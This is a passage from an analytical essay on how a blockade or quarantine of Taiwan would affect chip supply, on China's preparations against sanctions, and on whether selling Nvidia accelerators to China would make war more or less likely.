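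So if compute were the only consideration, an attacker should strike as early as possible. This reasoning has applied since at least 2023, when demand for AI chips took off, but China has not attacked. Either its leaders don't think American AI is dangerous enough to justify a war, or considerations that the example leaves out, such as the readiness of their forces and the cost to China's economy, matter more to them.

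### How long could Taiwan withstand a blockade?

A blockade would stop the fabs mainly by cutting off fuel. Taiwan imports more than 97% of its energy. Natural gas generates about 43% of its electricity and coal about 35%, according to a May 2026 editorial in the Taipei Times. Gas arrives at only three terminals. In early 2026 Taiwan reportedly had 10 or 11 days' worth in storage, and the legal minimum is due to rise to 14 days in 2027. Japan holds about two months' worth.

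*Lights Out?* (Cancian, 2025) reports on 26 wargames that CSIS ran to see how a blockade of Taiwan might unfold in 2028. The designers defined four levels of force for China, from coast guard boardings to attacks on Taiwan and American bases, and four for the other side, from a cautious Taiwan acting alone to American strikes on the mainland. The levels stayed fixed in 21 games, and players could escalate in the other five. Each turn covered one week. CSIS used models to estimate which merchant ships would sail, how many would get through, and how the cargo would affect Taiwan's electricity and economy.

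In every scenario in CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025), Taiwan's gas ran out after about 10 days. Without new deliveries, coal lasted seven weeks and oil lasted 20. With no imports, electricity fell to 20% of normal by the ninth week, enough only for emergency services. The Taipei Times figures give nearly the same result, since losing all gas and coal power would leave 22% of normal electricity.

The fabs might keep running for several weeks after the gas ran out. Coal and the remaining sources could still provide over half of normal power, and TSMC uses only about a tenth of the island's electricity. But the government would have to take that power from homes and other businesses, and an unstable grid could ruin wafers even if the fabs had priority. After the coal ran out, the government could hardly justify supplying the fabs.

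Fabs can cope with a shock smaller than a blockade. The Stimson Center notes that the war in Iran halted helium production in Qatar, which makes about a third of the world's supply. Fabs use helium, but TSMC's revenue still grew by 12% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second. A blockade would be much harder to endure because it would hit nearly every import at once.

The outcome of the blockade war games depended largely on the United States. Taiwan could defeat a blockade on its own if China used only its coast guard and other non-military ships. When China used submarines and mines, it sank 40% of the ships heading for Taiwan unless American forces intervened. With American escorts, convoys usually kept the island supplied, but often with very heavy losses. In one game, electricity fell to 35% of normal and recovered by the 20th week, but by then Taiwan and the United States had lost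 more than a hundred merchant ships. Two of the five free-play games escalated to general war, with American missiles hitting the Chinese mainland and Chinese missiles hitting Guam and Japan.

A blockade could therefore cut off America's chips for months without damaging a single fab, but Beijing could not count on keeping it limited. The games don't measure how likely a blockade is, since each began after Xi had ordered one. They also excluded nuclear weapons, so they probably understate the danger of escalation.

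### Could a quarantine cut off only America?

A blockade would stop chips going to Chinese factories as well as American ones, but a quarantine might let Beijing choose which shipments to stop. Bloomberg Economics suggests China could make aircraft flying to Taiwan declare their cargo or stop in China for inspection. If it did the same for departing flights, officials could hold up accelerators bound for the United States while letting through the ordinary chips that Chinese factories need. China would then get much of the benefit of denying chips to the United States while avoiding most of the economic loss.

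At the launch of the CSIS report, Scott Swift, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, said China could justify a quarantine by alleging that Taiwan had broken Chinese law, including laws on making or exporting chips. Beijing could therefore present a ban on shipping AI chips to America as its own export control.

Enforcing it would be difficult. Officers can board a ship that refuses to stop, but China would have to threaten to shoot down a cargo plane to stop it. Taiwan could also retaliate by halting chip exports to China, which would cause the losses Beijing was trying to avoid.

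A quarantine of ships alone would affect chip production more slowly, by cutting Taiwan's fuel imports. In July 2025 the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a hawkish Washington think tank, and a Taiwanese research institute ran an exercise on how China might interrupt Taiwan's gas and coal supplies without open war. FDD's *10 Takeaways From Simulated Attacks on Taiwan's Energy Sector* (2025) describes cyberattacks combined with economic and bureaucratic pressure. According to a related report quoted by Fox News, an "energy quarantine" could halve Taiwan's electricity within weeks and force its leaders to choose between supplying hospitals and chipmakers. Beijing could start or stop this kind of pressure with much less risk than a blockade, but it could not aim it at America alone, because fabs without electricity would also stop making chips for Chinese customers.

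## How well has China prepared for sanctions in a war over Taiwan?

A war over Taiwan would cut China off from the island's chips, and the United States and its allies would probably also impose sanctions, as they did on Russia in 2022, including a ban on selling China chips and chipmaking tools. Beijing has spent years preparing its economy to withstand foreign sanctions ("sanctions-proofing"). It has made the most progress with oil and grain, and the least in reducing its dependence on dollars and foreign customers.

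### What happened to Russia

Days after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, roughly half the total. Within weeks they blocked dealings with large banks such as VTB and Sberbank, and the European Union barred several Russian banks from the SWIFT payments messaging network. Washington restricted a long list of technology, including chips made abroad with American tools, and TSMC stopped supplying Russia. In December the G7 group of rich democracies barred their companies from shipping or insuring Russian oil sold above a set price. Officials had at first thought both the reserve freeze and the price cap unrealistic, according to *Sanctioning China in a Taiwan Crisis* (Vest and Kratz 2023), a study by the research firm Rhodium Group and the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank.

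The sanctions on Russia did less damage than most economists expected. In April 2022 the International Monetary Fund forecast that its economy would shrink by 8.5% that year. It shrank by about 2% and grew again in 2023. Russia kept selling oil, increasingly to China and India, and its central bank stopped a run on the rouble by restricting withdrawals and transfers abroad.

China could copy Russia's controls on money, but it could not rely, as Russia has, on a neighbour with a much larger economy that stayed out of the sanctions. However, China's economy is ten times the size of Russia's, so sanctions on China would do far more harm to the countries imposing them than sanctions on Russia have.

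### What did Beijing learn?

Within months of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, China set up a group of officials from several agencies to study the sanctions on Russia, the Wall Street Journal reported in *China Is Studying Russia's Sanctions Evasion to Prepare for Taiwan Conflict* (Kantchev and Wei, 2024). The group regularly sends reports to China's leaders, and officials visit Moscow for the work, according to a summary, *China explores ways to circumvent sanctions using Russia's example* (Artemchuk, 2024). LatestLY reports that the group answers to He Lifeng, the vice premier who oversees finance. Artemchuk and LatestLY both draw on the Journal's investigation.

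Chinese researchers have been more open. The Japan Times (2023) carried a review of more than 200 Chinese policy papers and academic articles published since Russia invaded Ukraine. Some proposed seizing American assets in China, issuing bonds denominated in gold, and forming a global network of companies already under American sanctions, which would have little more to lose by trading with China. Chen Hongxiang, a researcher at a regional branch of China's central bank, warned that Washington might use its sanctions on Russia as a model in a conflict over Taiwan. The newsletter csloh summarises other Chinese advice, which includes encouraging Europe to stay neutral. Some of the advice is that China should hold fewer dollar assets but owe more to Americans, so that it could respond in kind if Washington froze its money.

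These worries predate the war in Ukraine. In *The Logic of Partial RMB Internationalization*, Freymann and Heng (2025) studied two dozen commentaries by senior Chinese scholars, former officials and military officers. They found that such people had been preoccupied since 2018 with a possible "financial war", in which Washington would cut China off from the dollar or encourage speculators to attack its currency, the renminbi. Several advised Beijing to avoid a financial confrontation until it could manage without the dollar.

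Freymann and Heng found these texts by searching for relevant keywords, so the sample probably over-represents people who worry about the subject. They infer that China's leaders share the fears because the writers are senior and Beijing has adopted nearly all of their recommendations. One of the writers, the former state banker Li Ruogu, argued in 2019 that America would lose too much by using the dollar as a weapon unless the two countries were actually fighting. If Chinese leaders agree with him, they already expect financial sanctions in a war over Taiwan, and they would learn little from a louder American threat.

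### Reserves, gold and payments

At the end of 2022 China had $3.3 trillion in official reserves, including at least $1.1 trillion in American government bonds, according to Vest and Kratz. The simplest protection would be to hold fewer dollars. The dollar's share of the reserves fell from 79% in 1995 to 58% in 2014, and China has not published a figure for any later year. But switching to euros or yen would help only if Europe and Japan stayed out of the sanctions.

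China's central bank has also been reducing its official dollar holdings while Beijing builds up dollars elsewhere, according to War on the Rocks. The economist Brad Setser has found trillions of dollars in unacknowledged reserves at state banks, and Freymann and Heng put the possible total at $6 trillion. These dollars are harder to find, but a state bank would still need help from banks that obey American law to spend large amounts of them.

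Washington can't freeze gold stored in China. Gold rose from 5.5% of China's reserves in December 2024 to 8.3% in November 2025, mostly because the gold price went up by roughly 60%. The price rise alone would have taken gold's share to about 8.5% if the rest of the reserves had stayed the same. Al Majalla's *China's grand strategy reaches a critical juncture* presents the increase as the result of heavy buying. China may buy gold that it doesn't report, but the official figures do not show a rush out of dollars.

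China's alternative for payments is the Cross-Border Interbank Payment System (CIPS), which it launched in 2015 to settle renminbi payments between banks in different countries. CSIS counts 168 direct participants and 1,461 that connect through them. It also counts 42 central banks that have agreements with China to swap currencies. CIPS would be useful if it let China keep paying for essentials such as oil and ore, even if it didn't replace the dollar around the world.

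Only about a third of China's trade in goods is in renminbi, according to War on the Rocks, so under sanctions China would have to find another way to pay and be paid for most of its trade. Freymann and Heng report that more than half of China's cross-border transactions were in renminbi in 2024, but that figure can be misleading because it includes investment, such as purchases of Shanghai shares from Hong Kong.

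Trading partners also have to want the renminbi. Iran sells most of its oil to China and is about as cut off from the dollar as a country can be. Yet Greene reports in *The Hormuz Conflict and the Limits of Renminbi Internationalization* that intermediaries linked to Iran have regularly converted their renminbi into dollars and euros, and laundered the money through larger banks. If even Iran's traders want dollars, Brazil's probably won't be content with renminbi. The renminbi would become more attractive if China removed its controls on moving money abroad, but those controls protect China against capital flight in a crisis.

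### Could China live off its stocks?

Imported oil was long considered China's greatest weakness in a war. In 2023 China imported 11.3 million barrels a day and produced 4.2 million, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's New Measures for Control, Mobilization, and Resilience* (2024). About 80% of the imports came through the Strait of Malacca, which the U.S. Navy could try to close.

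China has responded by stockpiling oil. The US Energy Information Administration estimates that China added 1.1 million barrels a day in 2025 and had nearly 1.4 billion barrels by December, according to Business Today's *China stockpiled large amounts of oil before the Iran war* (2026). The data firm Kayrros put the stocks it could observe at 1.2 billion barrels in late 2025, according to The Economist's *China stockpiles oil, metals and food*. The estimates differ because China keeps the size of its reserves secret.

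The Iran war of 2026, which stopped most tanker traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, tested these preparations. Beijing banned exports of refined fuel, according to Semafor's *China could tap oil reserves as supply disruptions deepen* (2026). Hindustan Times' *How Xi Jinping turned oil from a weakness into a geopolitical weapon* reports that China's crude imports from March to July were 23% lower than a year earlier. In the second quarter, it reports, imports were down by 3.5 million barrels a day, but refineries processed only 1.6 million fewer.

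That leaves a gap of 1.9 million barrels a day. If China was adding to its stocks a year earlier at the average rate for 2025, it could have closed more than half of this gap just by no longer adding to them. This would explain why state companies' stocks were still nearly full, as The Straits Times' *While the world scrambles for oil, China sits on full tanks* (2026) reported in late June. It also fits with The Straits Times' *China taps commercial oil stocks to help weather Iran war shock* (2026), which found that weaker demand had helped more than drawing on reserves.

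A naval blockade would be much harder on China, because it could stop nearly all seaborne oil. At the 2023 import rate, reserves of 1.4 billion barrels would replace all imports for only about four months. Gabriel Collins, who co-wrote the TSMC takeover scenario, estimates that China could last two to four years, but he assumes aggressive rationing and extra oil from Russian pipelines. Without new pipelines, he thinks each 100 million barrels of reserves would last about two months, which is 1.7 million barrels a day. Even with China's own production and its existing pipelines, the total would be less than half of its normal supply. The armed forces could keep fighting on this much oil, but civilian life would be very different.

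China would find sanctions alone easier to withstand, since Iran and Russia have both kept selling it oil while under sanctions themselves. China also has plenty of coal, which provides about 61% of its energy. It imports over 40% of its natural gas, but gas generates only about 3% of its electricity, so China is far less exposed than Taiwan.

Its food stocks are even larger relative to its needs. In 2022 the US Department of Agriculture estimated that China, with 18% of the world's people, held 69% of the world's corn reserves, 60% of its rice and 51% of its wheat. The exact amounts are secret, and the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission doubts that even Chinese officials know how much of the grain is usable. Soybeans are the main gap, because China imports about four times as many as it grows. It uses them mostly for animal feed and cooking oil, so losing the imports would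 make pork more expensive but would not cause famine. Brazil has also overtaken the United States as the main supplier.

### Laws and rare earths

In 2021 China passed the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. It lets the government refuse visas to people who help impose sanctions on China, freeze their assets there and ban business with them. It also lets Chinese companies sue firms that comply with those sanctions. Regulations followed in March 2025, and in May 2026 Beijing issued a blocking order, which forbids companies to comply with particular foreign sanctions.

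A multinational company might then have to break Chinese law to obey American law. This would be a serious problem for a carmaker with large factories in China. A bank would probably obey American law, because it can't do much international business without dollars. According to Freymann and Heng, Chinese companies themselves have largely respected American sanctions on Russia and Iran.

China can also threaten to withhold goods of its own. Rhodium Group's *Retaliation and Resilience*, the follow-up to the 2023 study, predicts that Beijing would restrict goods the G7 can't easily replace rather than match each sanction with a similar one. These goods include pharmaceutical ingredients, graphite for batteries, and rare earths, the metals used in powerful magnets for motors, missiles and chipmaking machines.

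In April 2025 Beijing tried out export controls of its own by requiring licences for exports of several rare earths and magnets. Within two months some foreign carmakers had to halt production lines. In October it claimed authority over certain goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths, much as Washington does over chips made with American tools. It later suspended the October rules while the two governments negotiated over a general licence, according to AllMind's *Unpacking China Committee minerals report*.

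This threat could well discourage sanctions over a quarantine, when some governments would be looking for a reason to hold back. It would probably be less of a deterrent after an invasion. It may also weaken as other countries open mines and magnet factories. Rhodium Group expects China to become less able to retaliate over the next few years as Western supply chains move away from it, while its renminbi payment networks continue to grow.

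### Can China stockpile chips and the tools to make them?

Chinese companies have bought chips and chipmaking machines ahead of each round of American controls. They spent $49.6 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, 35% more than the year before, according to the industry association SEMI. Much of this was for new fabs, but companies also bought early because they expected tighter rules. No reliable public figure exists for how many chips or spare machines China has in reserve.

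Finished chips keep for years, and a missile needs only a modest number of them, so the armed forces could easily store enough for a long war. A phone manufacturer uses far too many chips to store that long a supply, and its stock would soon be out of date. Chipmaking machines are even harder to stockpile usefully, because they need foreign spare parts and fabs need chemicals that spoil. China's own EUV programme is unlikely to solve this problem before 2030.

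Beijing filled its oil tanks in 2025 but has kept most of the approved H200s, Nvidia's AI accelerators, out of the mainland in 2026, perhaps because it thinks relying on Nvidia would hold back Huawei.

### How much could sanctions put at risk?

Vest and Kratz considered a mild case and an extreme one. In the mild case, the G7 blocks a few small banks with military ties. This would do little, because military companies could borrow from other Chinese banks. In the extreme case, the G7 blocks China's central bank, its finance ministry and its four largest commercial banks. The first three rows of the table cover the extreme case. The other rows come from the follow-up study and cover G7-wide sanctions combined with Chinese retaliation.

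| What would be at risk | Amount | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese reserves and bank assets abroad | $3.7 trillion | Vest and Kratz |
| A year's trade and investment payments | $3 trillion | Vest and Kratz |
| G7 banking assets in China | $178 billion | Vest and Kratz |
| G7 imports that China could restrict | $477 billion | Rhodium Group |
| G7 direct investment in China | $460 billion | Rhodium Group |
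| G7 goods exports to China | $358 billion | Rhodium Group |

The $3 trillion measures how much business sanctions would interrupt, not how much China would lose. The four big banks hold about 39% of Chinese banks' foreign assets, and the study assumes they also handle 39% of the country's $7.85 trillion in yearly trade and investment flows. Companies could eventually move to other banks. A weaker renminbi would also make Chinese exports cheaper, and China's trade surplus would keep bringing in dollars. The study therefore predicts a severe shock but not a lasting shortage of foreign currency.

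Narrower sanctions can hurt the countries that impose them more than they hurt China. Sanctions on China's aerospace industry would directly affect $2.2 billion of G7 exports, but if China retaliated by refusing foreign aircraft and parts, another $33 billion would be at risk.

China's reliance on foreign customers is harder to reduce than its need for foreign supplies. More than 100 million Chinese jobs depend on demand from abroad, nearly 45 million of them on demand from the G7, according to Rhodium Group. China's trade surplus reached a record $992 billion in 2024 and was on course to grow in 2025, according to the 2025 report of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, republished by WITA. In November 2026 the commission noted another record for the third quarter. China has therefore become more dependent on exports while reducing its need for foreign oil and technology.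 The government could support exporters with public money for a while, but Chinese consumers could not quickly replace lost American and European demand.

Whether China would lose those customers would depend on how it acted against Taiwan. Nearly all the officials and experts consulted for the 2023 study expected sanctions if China seized Taiwan by force, but they disagreed about which lesser actions should trigger them. A quarantine might therefore bring only light or slow sanctions, which gives Beijing another reason to prefer a quarantine to an invasion.

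### How tight would a wartime chip ban be?

Russia's experience suggests that armed forces can evade a chip ban. In August 2022 the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, reported finding at least 450 kinds of foreign-made component in 27 Russian weapons and military systems. Researchers at the Kyiv School of Economics later estimated that Russia's imports of the goods most useful for making weapons were only about 10% lower in most of 2023 than before the sanctions. Traders sent the goods through China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. Kantchev and Wei write that China has supplied Russia with everything from microelectronics to washing machines.

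A ban on China would probably leak less than the one on Russia, because Russia can get chips through China, while China has no comparable country to trade through. China also needs many more chips than Russia does. It imports over $350 billion worth a year, which smugglers could not replace. If the fabs in Taiwan had stopped, there would be few new leading-edge chips to smuggle, although accelerators already in other Asian countries might reach China. Chipmaking machines are easier to control than chips, since buyers need the manufacturers' help to keep them running.

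In wartime, China's forces would probably get most of the ordinary foreign chips they needed, while its electronics factories and AI companies would run short. The shortages would do heavy economic damage but little to stop an invasion in progress. Vest and Kratz cite recent studies suggesting that, without foreign military help, Taiwan probably could not hold out long enough for sanctions to weaken China's forces.

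### Does a ban in peacetime waste a threat?

McKinney and Harris, who proposed threatening to destroy TSMC's fabs, have also warned against relying too heavily on trade restrictions in peacetime. Pham and Scholten take up their argument that the more China has already lost to these restrictions, the less it would lose by going to war. Washington can't deter an invasion by threatening to withhold accelerators that it already withholds. Peacetime restrictions also give China years to find substitutes, which weakens later threats to cut off more technology.

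The lost threat differs slightly from the lost stake. If war stops Taiwan's fabs, China loses their chips whatever Washington decides. The lost threat concerns what the United States and its allies could choose to withhold from China, including Dutch chipmaking machines and American software.

The main reply is that controls weaken China's armed forces and industry now, while a threat works only if Beijing believes it. Pham and Scholten concede a short-term case for the controls, because advanced chips are important for autonomous weapons, military command and mass surveillance. But they think China's push towards self-sufficiency outweighs this, especially since American policy has been too inconsistent to hold China back for long. They would limit the controls to technology with direct military uses and state the conditions for lifting them, so that China would gain from restraint.

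The two effects can be compared using the formula from the section on mechanisms, in which wartime sanctions are part of C, the other costs of war. If a complete technology ban would account for 10 of the 60 points in C, and peacetime controls have already imposed 6 of those, C falls to 54 and an attack looks 6 points more attractive. But Taiwan's political value was 100, so each percentage point that the controls take off China's chance of success makes an attack 1 point less attractive. The controls would have to reduce that chance by more than 6 percentage points to make an attack less attractive overall.

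These numbers are invented, but a reduction that large seems unlikely in the next few years. Most weapons use older chips that the controls don't cover, and China can reserve its best chips for military work. The effect could be much greater in the 2030s if AI becomes central to warfare and China is still short of compute.

The United States and its allies may also have lost less of their ability to threaten China with sanctions, because China still buys ordinary chips, Dutch immersion lithography machines and American design software, all of which they could cut off in a war. Washington briefly restricted the software in 2025 but lifted the restrictions that July. Existing controls may even make threats of further ones more believable, since the United States, Japan and the Netherlands have shown that they can act together at some cost to their own companies.

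The threat of sanctions is probably more credible to Xi than it was to Putin. Some writers doubt that such threats deter anyone, and The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* points out that repeated threats did not stop Putin from invading Ukraine. But Putin may have expected much milder sanctions, since Western officials themselves had not thought they would freeze his central bank's reserves. Beijing has now seen them do it. Washington would lose nothing by imposing sanctions early if the threat never worked, but the threat is probably worth more to Washington if the sanctions have not already been imposed.

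By restricting rare earth exports in 2025, China likewise gave other governments a reason to find new suppliers before a war, even though the threat of restrictions would matter most during one.

### Do the preparations mean that Beijing plans to attack?

China would have good reasons to make nearly all of these preparations even if it never meant to fight. Tens of millions of people died in its famine of 1959 to 1961, and some provinces ran short of energy in 2021. Beijing began promoting the renminbi abroad after the 2008 financial crisis left Chinese exporters short of dollar credit. Business Today reports that the oil purchases of 2025 coincided with low prices, sanctions on Russia, Iran and Venezuela, and a new law requiring companies to hold larger reserves. The Iran war then showed how useful the oil could be even without a conflict over Taiwan.

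This makes the preparations weak evidence of a plan to attack. For example, if China were 95% likely to stockpile this much when planning a war and 80% likely to do so otherwise, someone who had thought there was a 5% chance that it was planning one should raise that estimate only to about 6%.

The timing of China's grain stockpiling doesn't suggest a war plan. Year-end stocks of corn peaked in 2016 and those of wheat and rice in 2019, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. In 2024 the commission found no evidence that China was preparing for an imminent war, and noted that China's language about Taiwan was milder than before its past conflicts. According to the Taipei Times, the commission again saw no sign of an imminent attack in 2025, but warned that the United States and its allies could no longer count on having ample time to prepare.

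The New Lines Institute, by contrast, thinks China is increasingly designing its payment systems to blunt American sanctions, and that this kind of shift could be an early warning of a confrontation over Taiwan. A sudden change would be a more plausible warning than a gradual one. If China quickly moved its reserves out of reach of Western governments, or ordered state companies to bring their money home, peacetime economic policy would be a much less convincing explanation.

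Even defensive preparations could weaken deterrence, though. If China filled its oil tanks because it feared another crisis in the Gulf, that oil would still be available if it later considered a war over Taiwan. Its leaders would expect sanctions to do less damage and might be somewhat more willing to accept them.

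## Would selling China more chips make war less likely?

If denying China chips makes war more likely by giving it less to lose from one, the obvious remedy is to sell it more of the chips Taiwan makes. Ben Thompson would sell China these chips but withhold the machines it needs to make its own. Pham and Scholten would keep controls but make them narrower and temporary. Sales can restore China's dependence on Taiwan only if Chinese companies buy the chips, and since 2025 Beijing has discouraged or blocked most of the purchases Washington allowed.

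### Thompson's proposal

Thompson set out his plan in Stratechery in February 2025, calling parts of it "distasteful" and "even downright dangerous". He would let Chinese companies, including Huawei, order chips from TSMC and buy Nvidia's best accelerators. Washington could offer this as part of a wider agreement with Beijing. Huawei's founder reportedly told Xi that the company could manage without foreign chipmakers. Thompson predicts that Huawei would go back to TSMC anyway, because TSMC's chips are much better than SMIC's and the gap is growing. SMIC would then get fewer orders, and China would be in less of a hurry to replace TSMC.

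Selling Nvidia's chips to companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba would also keep their programmers using CUDA, Nvidia's software for its processors, and leave Huawei's Ascend accelerators with fewer customers.

Thompson would also close the loopholes in the ban on chipmaking machines. SMIC's 7-nanometre process relies almost entirely on Western equipment, so a stricter ban would hold SMIC back. He accepts that this would encourage China to develop its own machines and cost Western toolmakers revenue they need for research.

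The rest of the plan would reduce America's dependence on Taiwan by subsidizing American fabs that make older chips and Intel's production of Nvidia accelerators. China's dependence on TSMC is meant to discourage an attack until those fabs are ready. In January 2026 Stratechery welcomed Trump's decision to allow H200 sales, but Washington has not let Huawei return to TSMC.

### Why chips and machines have different effects

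Selling chips to China increases what it would lose in a war, because a Chinese company that buys an Nvidia accelerator will need Taiwan again for the next one. Selling chipmaking machines to SMIC eventually reduces that loss by making it better able to replace Taiwan.

But chips keep working after the seller stops deliveries. Suppose Chinese companies buy 500,000 accelerators a year, each lasting five years, and a war cuts off the supply after three years. They would still have all 1.5 million, none of which would wear out for another two years, and would lose only the chips they had expected to buy later. So a sale adds to China's computing power at once, but it gives China more to lose in a war only if China expects sales to continue. A single large delivery followed by a new ban would add to China's computing power without giving it another reason to avoid war.

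Having Huawei's chips made at TSMC would tie China to TSMC more closely than buying chips from Nvidia would. Engineers design a chip for a particular manufacturing process, and moving the design to another foundry can take a year or more. If Huawei had designed its next few processors for TSMC, a war would stop its supply and make much of that work useless. Huawei accounted for about 14% of TSMC's revenue in 2019, the year before Washington cut it off. Access to TSMC is therefore probably the more effective half of Thompson's offer, but Washington has never tried it.

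It would be costly for American companies, though. TSMC already can't make enough chips for its customers, and its chief executive expects large increases in capacity only in 2028 and 2029. Until then, making wafers for Huawei would mostly mean making fewer for companies such as Nvidia and AMD.

### China wanted its own chips before the controls

In 2014, when Chinese companies could buy almost any chip, Beijing published a plan to catch up with the world's leading chipmakers by 2030 and set up a national investment fund to help. Its 2015 industrial plan, Made in China 2025, included a target, usually quoted as 70%, for the share of the country's chips to be made at home by 2025. The fund raised about 139 billion yuan in its first round, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion (about $47 billion) in 2024. The five-year plan that China adopted in 2026 again makes self-sufficiency in advanced chips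 a central aim, according to Pham and Scholten.

The research firm IC Insights estimated that factories in China made about 17% of the chips sold there in 2021, the last full year before the general controls, and that foreign-owned factories accounted for more than half of that share. China still imports over $350 billion worth of chips a year, so it can't have come close to its target of 70% by 2025.

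China's drive for self-sufficiency began when chip sales were almost unrestricted, which is evidence against the idea that selling it chips would end the drive. But this history also supports Thompson to some extent. While Chinese companies could choose, they mostly chose foreign chips, and the government's spending achieved much less than it had hoped. The controls gave those companies a commercial reason to want self-sufficiency too.

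### What did Beijing do when Washington allowed sales?

The H20 is a weakened accelerator that Nvidia designed to comply with the 2023 rules. The Trump administration stopped its sale to China in April 2025 and allowed it again in July. Jensen Huang agreed to give the US government 15% of the revenue from Nvidia's AI chip sales in China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. But the temporary ban had alarmed Beijing, and officials began pushing companies towards Chinese accelerators, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made matters worse by saying on television that the aim was to get Chinese developers addicted to American technology. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20 and discouraged companies from buying it.

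Washington then offered China the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that "very few" H200s had reached mainland China or Hong Kong by July 2026, seven months after Trump announced the offer (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

Around that time, Chinese officials reportedly told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could apply to import limited numbers of H200s to train AI models. For inference, which means running a trained model, Beijing wanted them to prioritize Chinese chips. Beijing might approve fewer than 200,000 H200s in total, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*.

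ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200 chips by mid-August, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). American licences are thought to allow each company up to 100,000, but Beijing requires them to keep most of these outside the mainland, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). The November rule on rented computing has since made keeping chips abroad much harder too.

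Two unnamed people's claim that 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At an assumed $30,000 each, the chips would be worth $18 billion. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales to China for the quarter to 25 October, and H200 sales to China made up less than 1% of its data-centre revenue in the previous quarter. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the chips as sold, or the two people were mistaken.

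Chinese companies want Nvidia's hardware. CNA reports that the price of a server with eight H200s roughly tripled in a year, to more than $900,000 by the end of October. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered over 3 million of a less powerful Nvidia card, the RTX Pro 5500, with a combined list price above $35 billion. So Thompson is probably right that the companies would buy Nvidia's chips if they could choose freely. But Beijing has to approve large imports, and it has mostly allowed H200s only for training, where Chinese chips are weakest.

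### Did spending on Chinese chips slow down?

There is no sign that it did. The research firm IDC estimates that Huawei shipped 572,000 accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier, while Nvidia's shipments fell by 44% to 678,000 (The Standard, *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*). Nine of the 11 Chinese chipmakers that IDC tracks increased their shipments. Tao cites SMIC's own figures, which show that its capacity grew by about 10% in the year to September.

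IDC's figure for the first half of 2025 is well above the 200,000 AI chips that Kessler had said Huawei could make in the whole year. IDC may count weaker chips that Kessler left out, or Huawei may have been using up processors that TSMC had made earlier. Either way, counting chips makes Huawei look closer to Nvidia than it is, because Nvidia's best chips are more powerful.

The events of 2026 aren't a fair test of Thompson's plan, because so few H200s reached China. Chinese chipmakers kept expanding while American chips were scarce, as he would expect. The events do show that permission from Washington is not enough to bring back China's dependence on American chips. We still don't know what would happen if Beijing let its companies buy as many of the best chips as they wanted.

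Chinese chipmakers might not shrink even if China could buy more foreign chips. ServerNews reports that Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, acknowledged that the company can't make enough accelerators to meet demand in China. While the shortage lasts, companies could buy every chip from both Nvidia and Huawei, so imports would add to Chinese production without replacing it. China would have more to lose in a war while the imports continued, but it would also keep getting closer to not needing them.

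The same figures suggest China has lost less of its stake than critics of the controls fear. IDC gives Nvidia 34% of the Chinese market, and TSMC makes nearly all of Nvidia's accelerators. Yet Nvidia said in August that its revenue from Chinese data centres was near zero, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. IDC doesn't say which Nvidia products it counted or whether they included smuggled ones. If its total is roughly right, Chinese companies are getting hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips that don't appear in Nvidia's sales to Chinese data centres, and a war would cut those off too.

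### The case for keeping the controls

Supporters of the controls point out that accelerators would strengthen China as soon as they arrived, while any effect on its willingness to fight is speculative. Thompson concedes the first point, writing that his plan would "unleash China in terms of AI", but he thinks DeepSeek's success shows that cutting China off completely may not be possible.

But people in China say the controls hurt. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said November's restrictions on rented computing set "everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecoms analyst, told the state-run Global Times that the gap between the best American and Chinese models could last for quite some time, partly because large training clusters cost so much. Their agreement makes their claims somewhat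 more credible, because they have reasons to exaggerate in opposite directions. Tencent wants the restrictions lifted, while the Global Times usually stresses China's progress.

How much a delay is worth depends on how soon AI becomes decisive. The International Center for Law & Economics argues that controls could give the United States a strategic advantage if this happens within two or three years. If it takes a decade or more, China would probably have its own advanced chip industry by then, and the controls would have hurt American companies and perhaps made Taiwan less safe for little benefit.

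Another objection is that China can't feel secure about a supply that Washington can cut off at any time. Xu made a similar point when he explained why China wants its own chips. He said that Chinese chips are less powerful than imported ones but their supply is guaranteed, and that Chinese people do not accept a future in which outsiders decide which products they can have.

Copeland's trade expectations theory leads to the same conclusion. In the earlier hypothetical example, depending on an import was worthwhile only if the chance of continued trade was above one in three. After the reversals over the H20, Chinese officials could reasonably think the chance of continued trade in Nvidia's chips is lower than that. If so, it would make sense for them to refuse most of the H200s, even though the chips are useful.

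Supporters also argue that Taiwan's safety depends much more on whether China expects to win than on China's stake in Taiwan's chips. In the invented figures used earlier, raising China's chance of success from 50% to 65% did as much to encourage an attack as removing three-quarters of that stake. Weapons sales to Taiwan affect China's chance of success more directly. The Trump administration has still not approved a $14 billion weapons package for Taiwan, which Zack Cooper of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, called "probably the most important issue to watch right now", according to Fakti.bg's *Expert*. But Washington could sell both chips to China and weapons to Taiwan, so this argument is about priorities and doesn't show that chip sales would be harmful.

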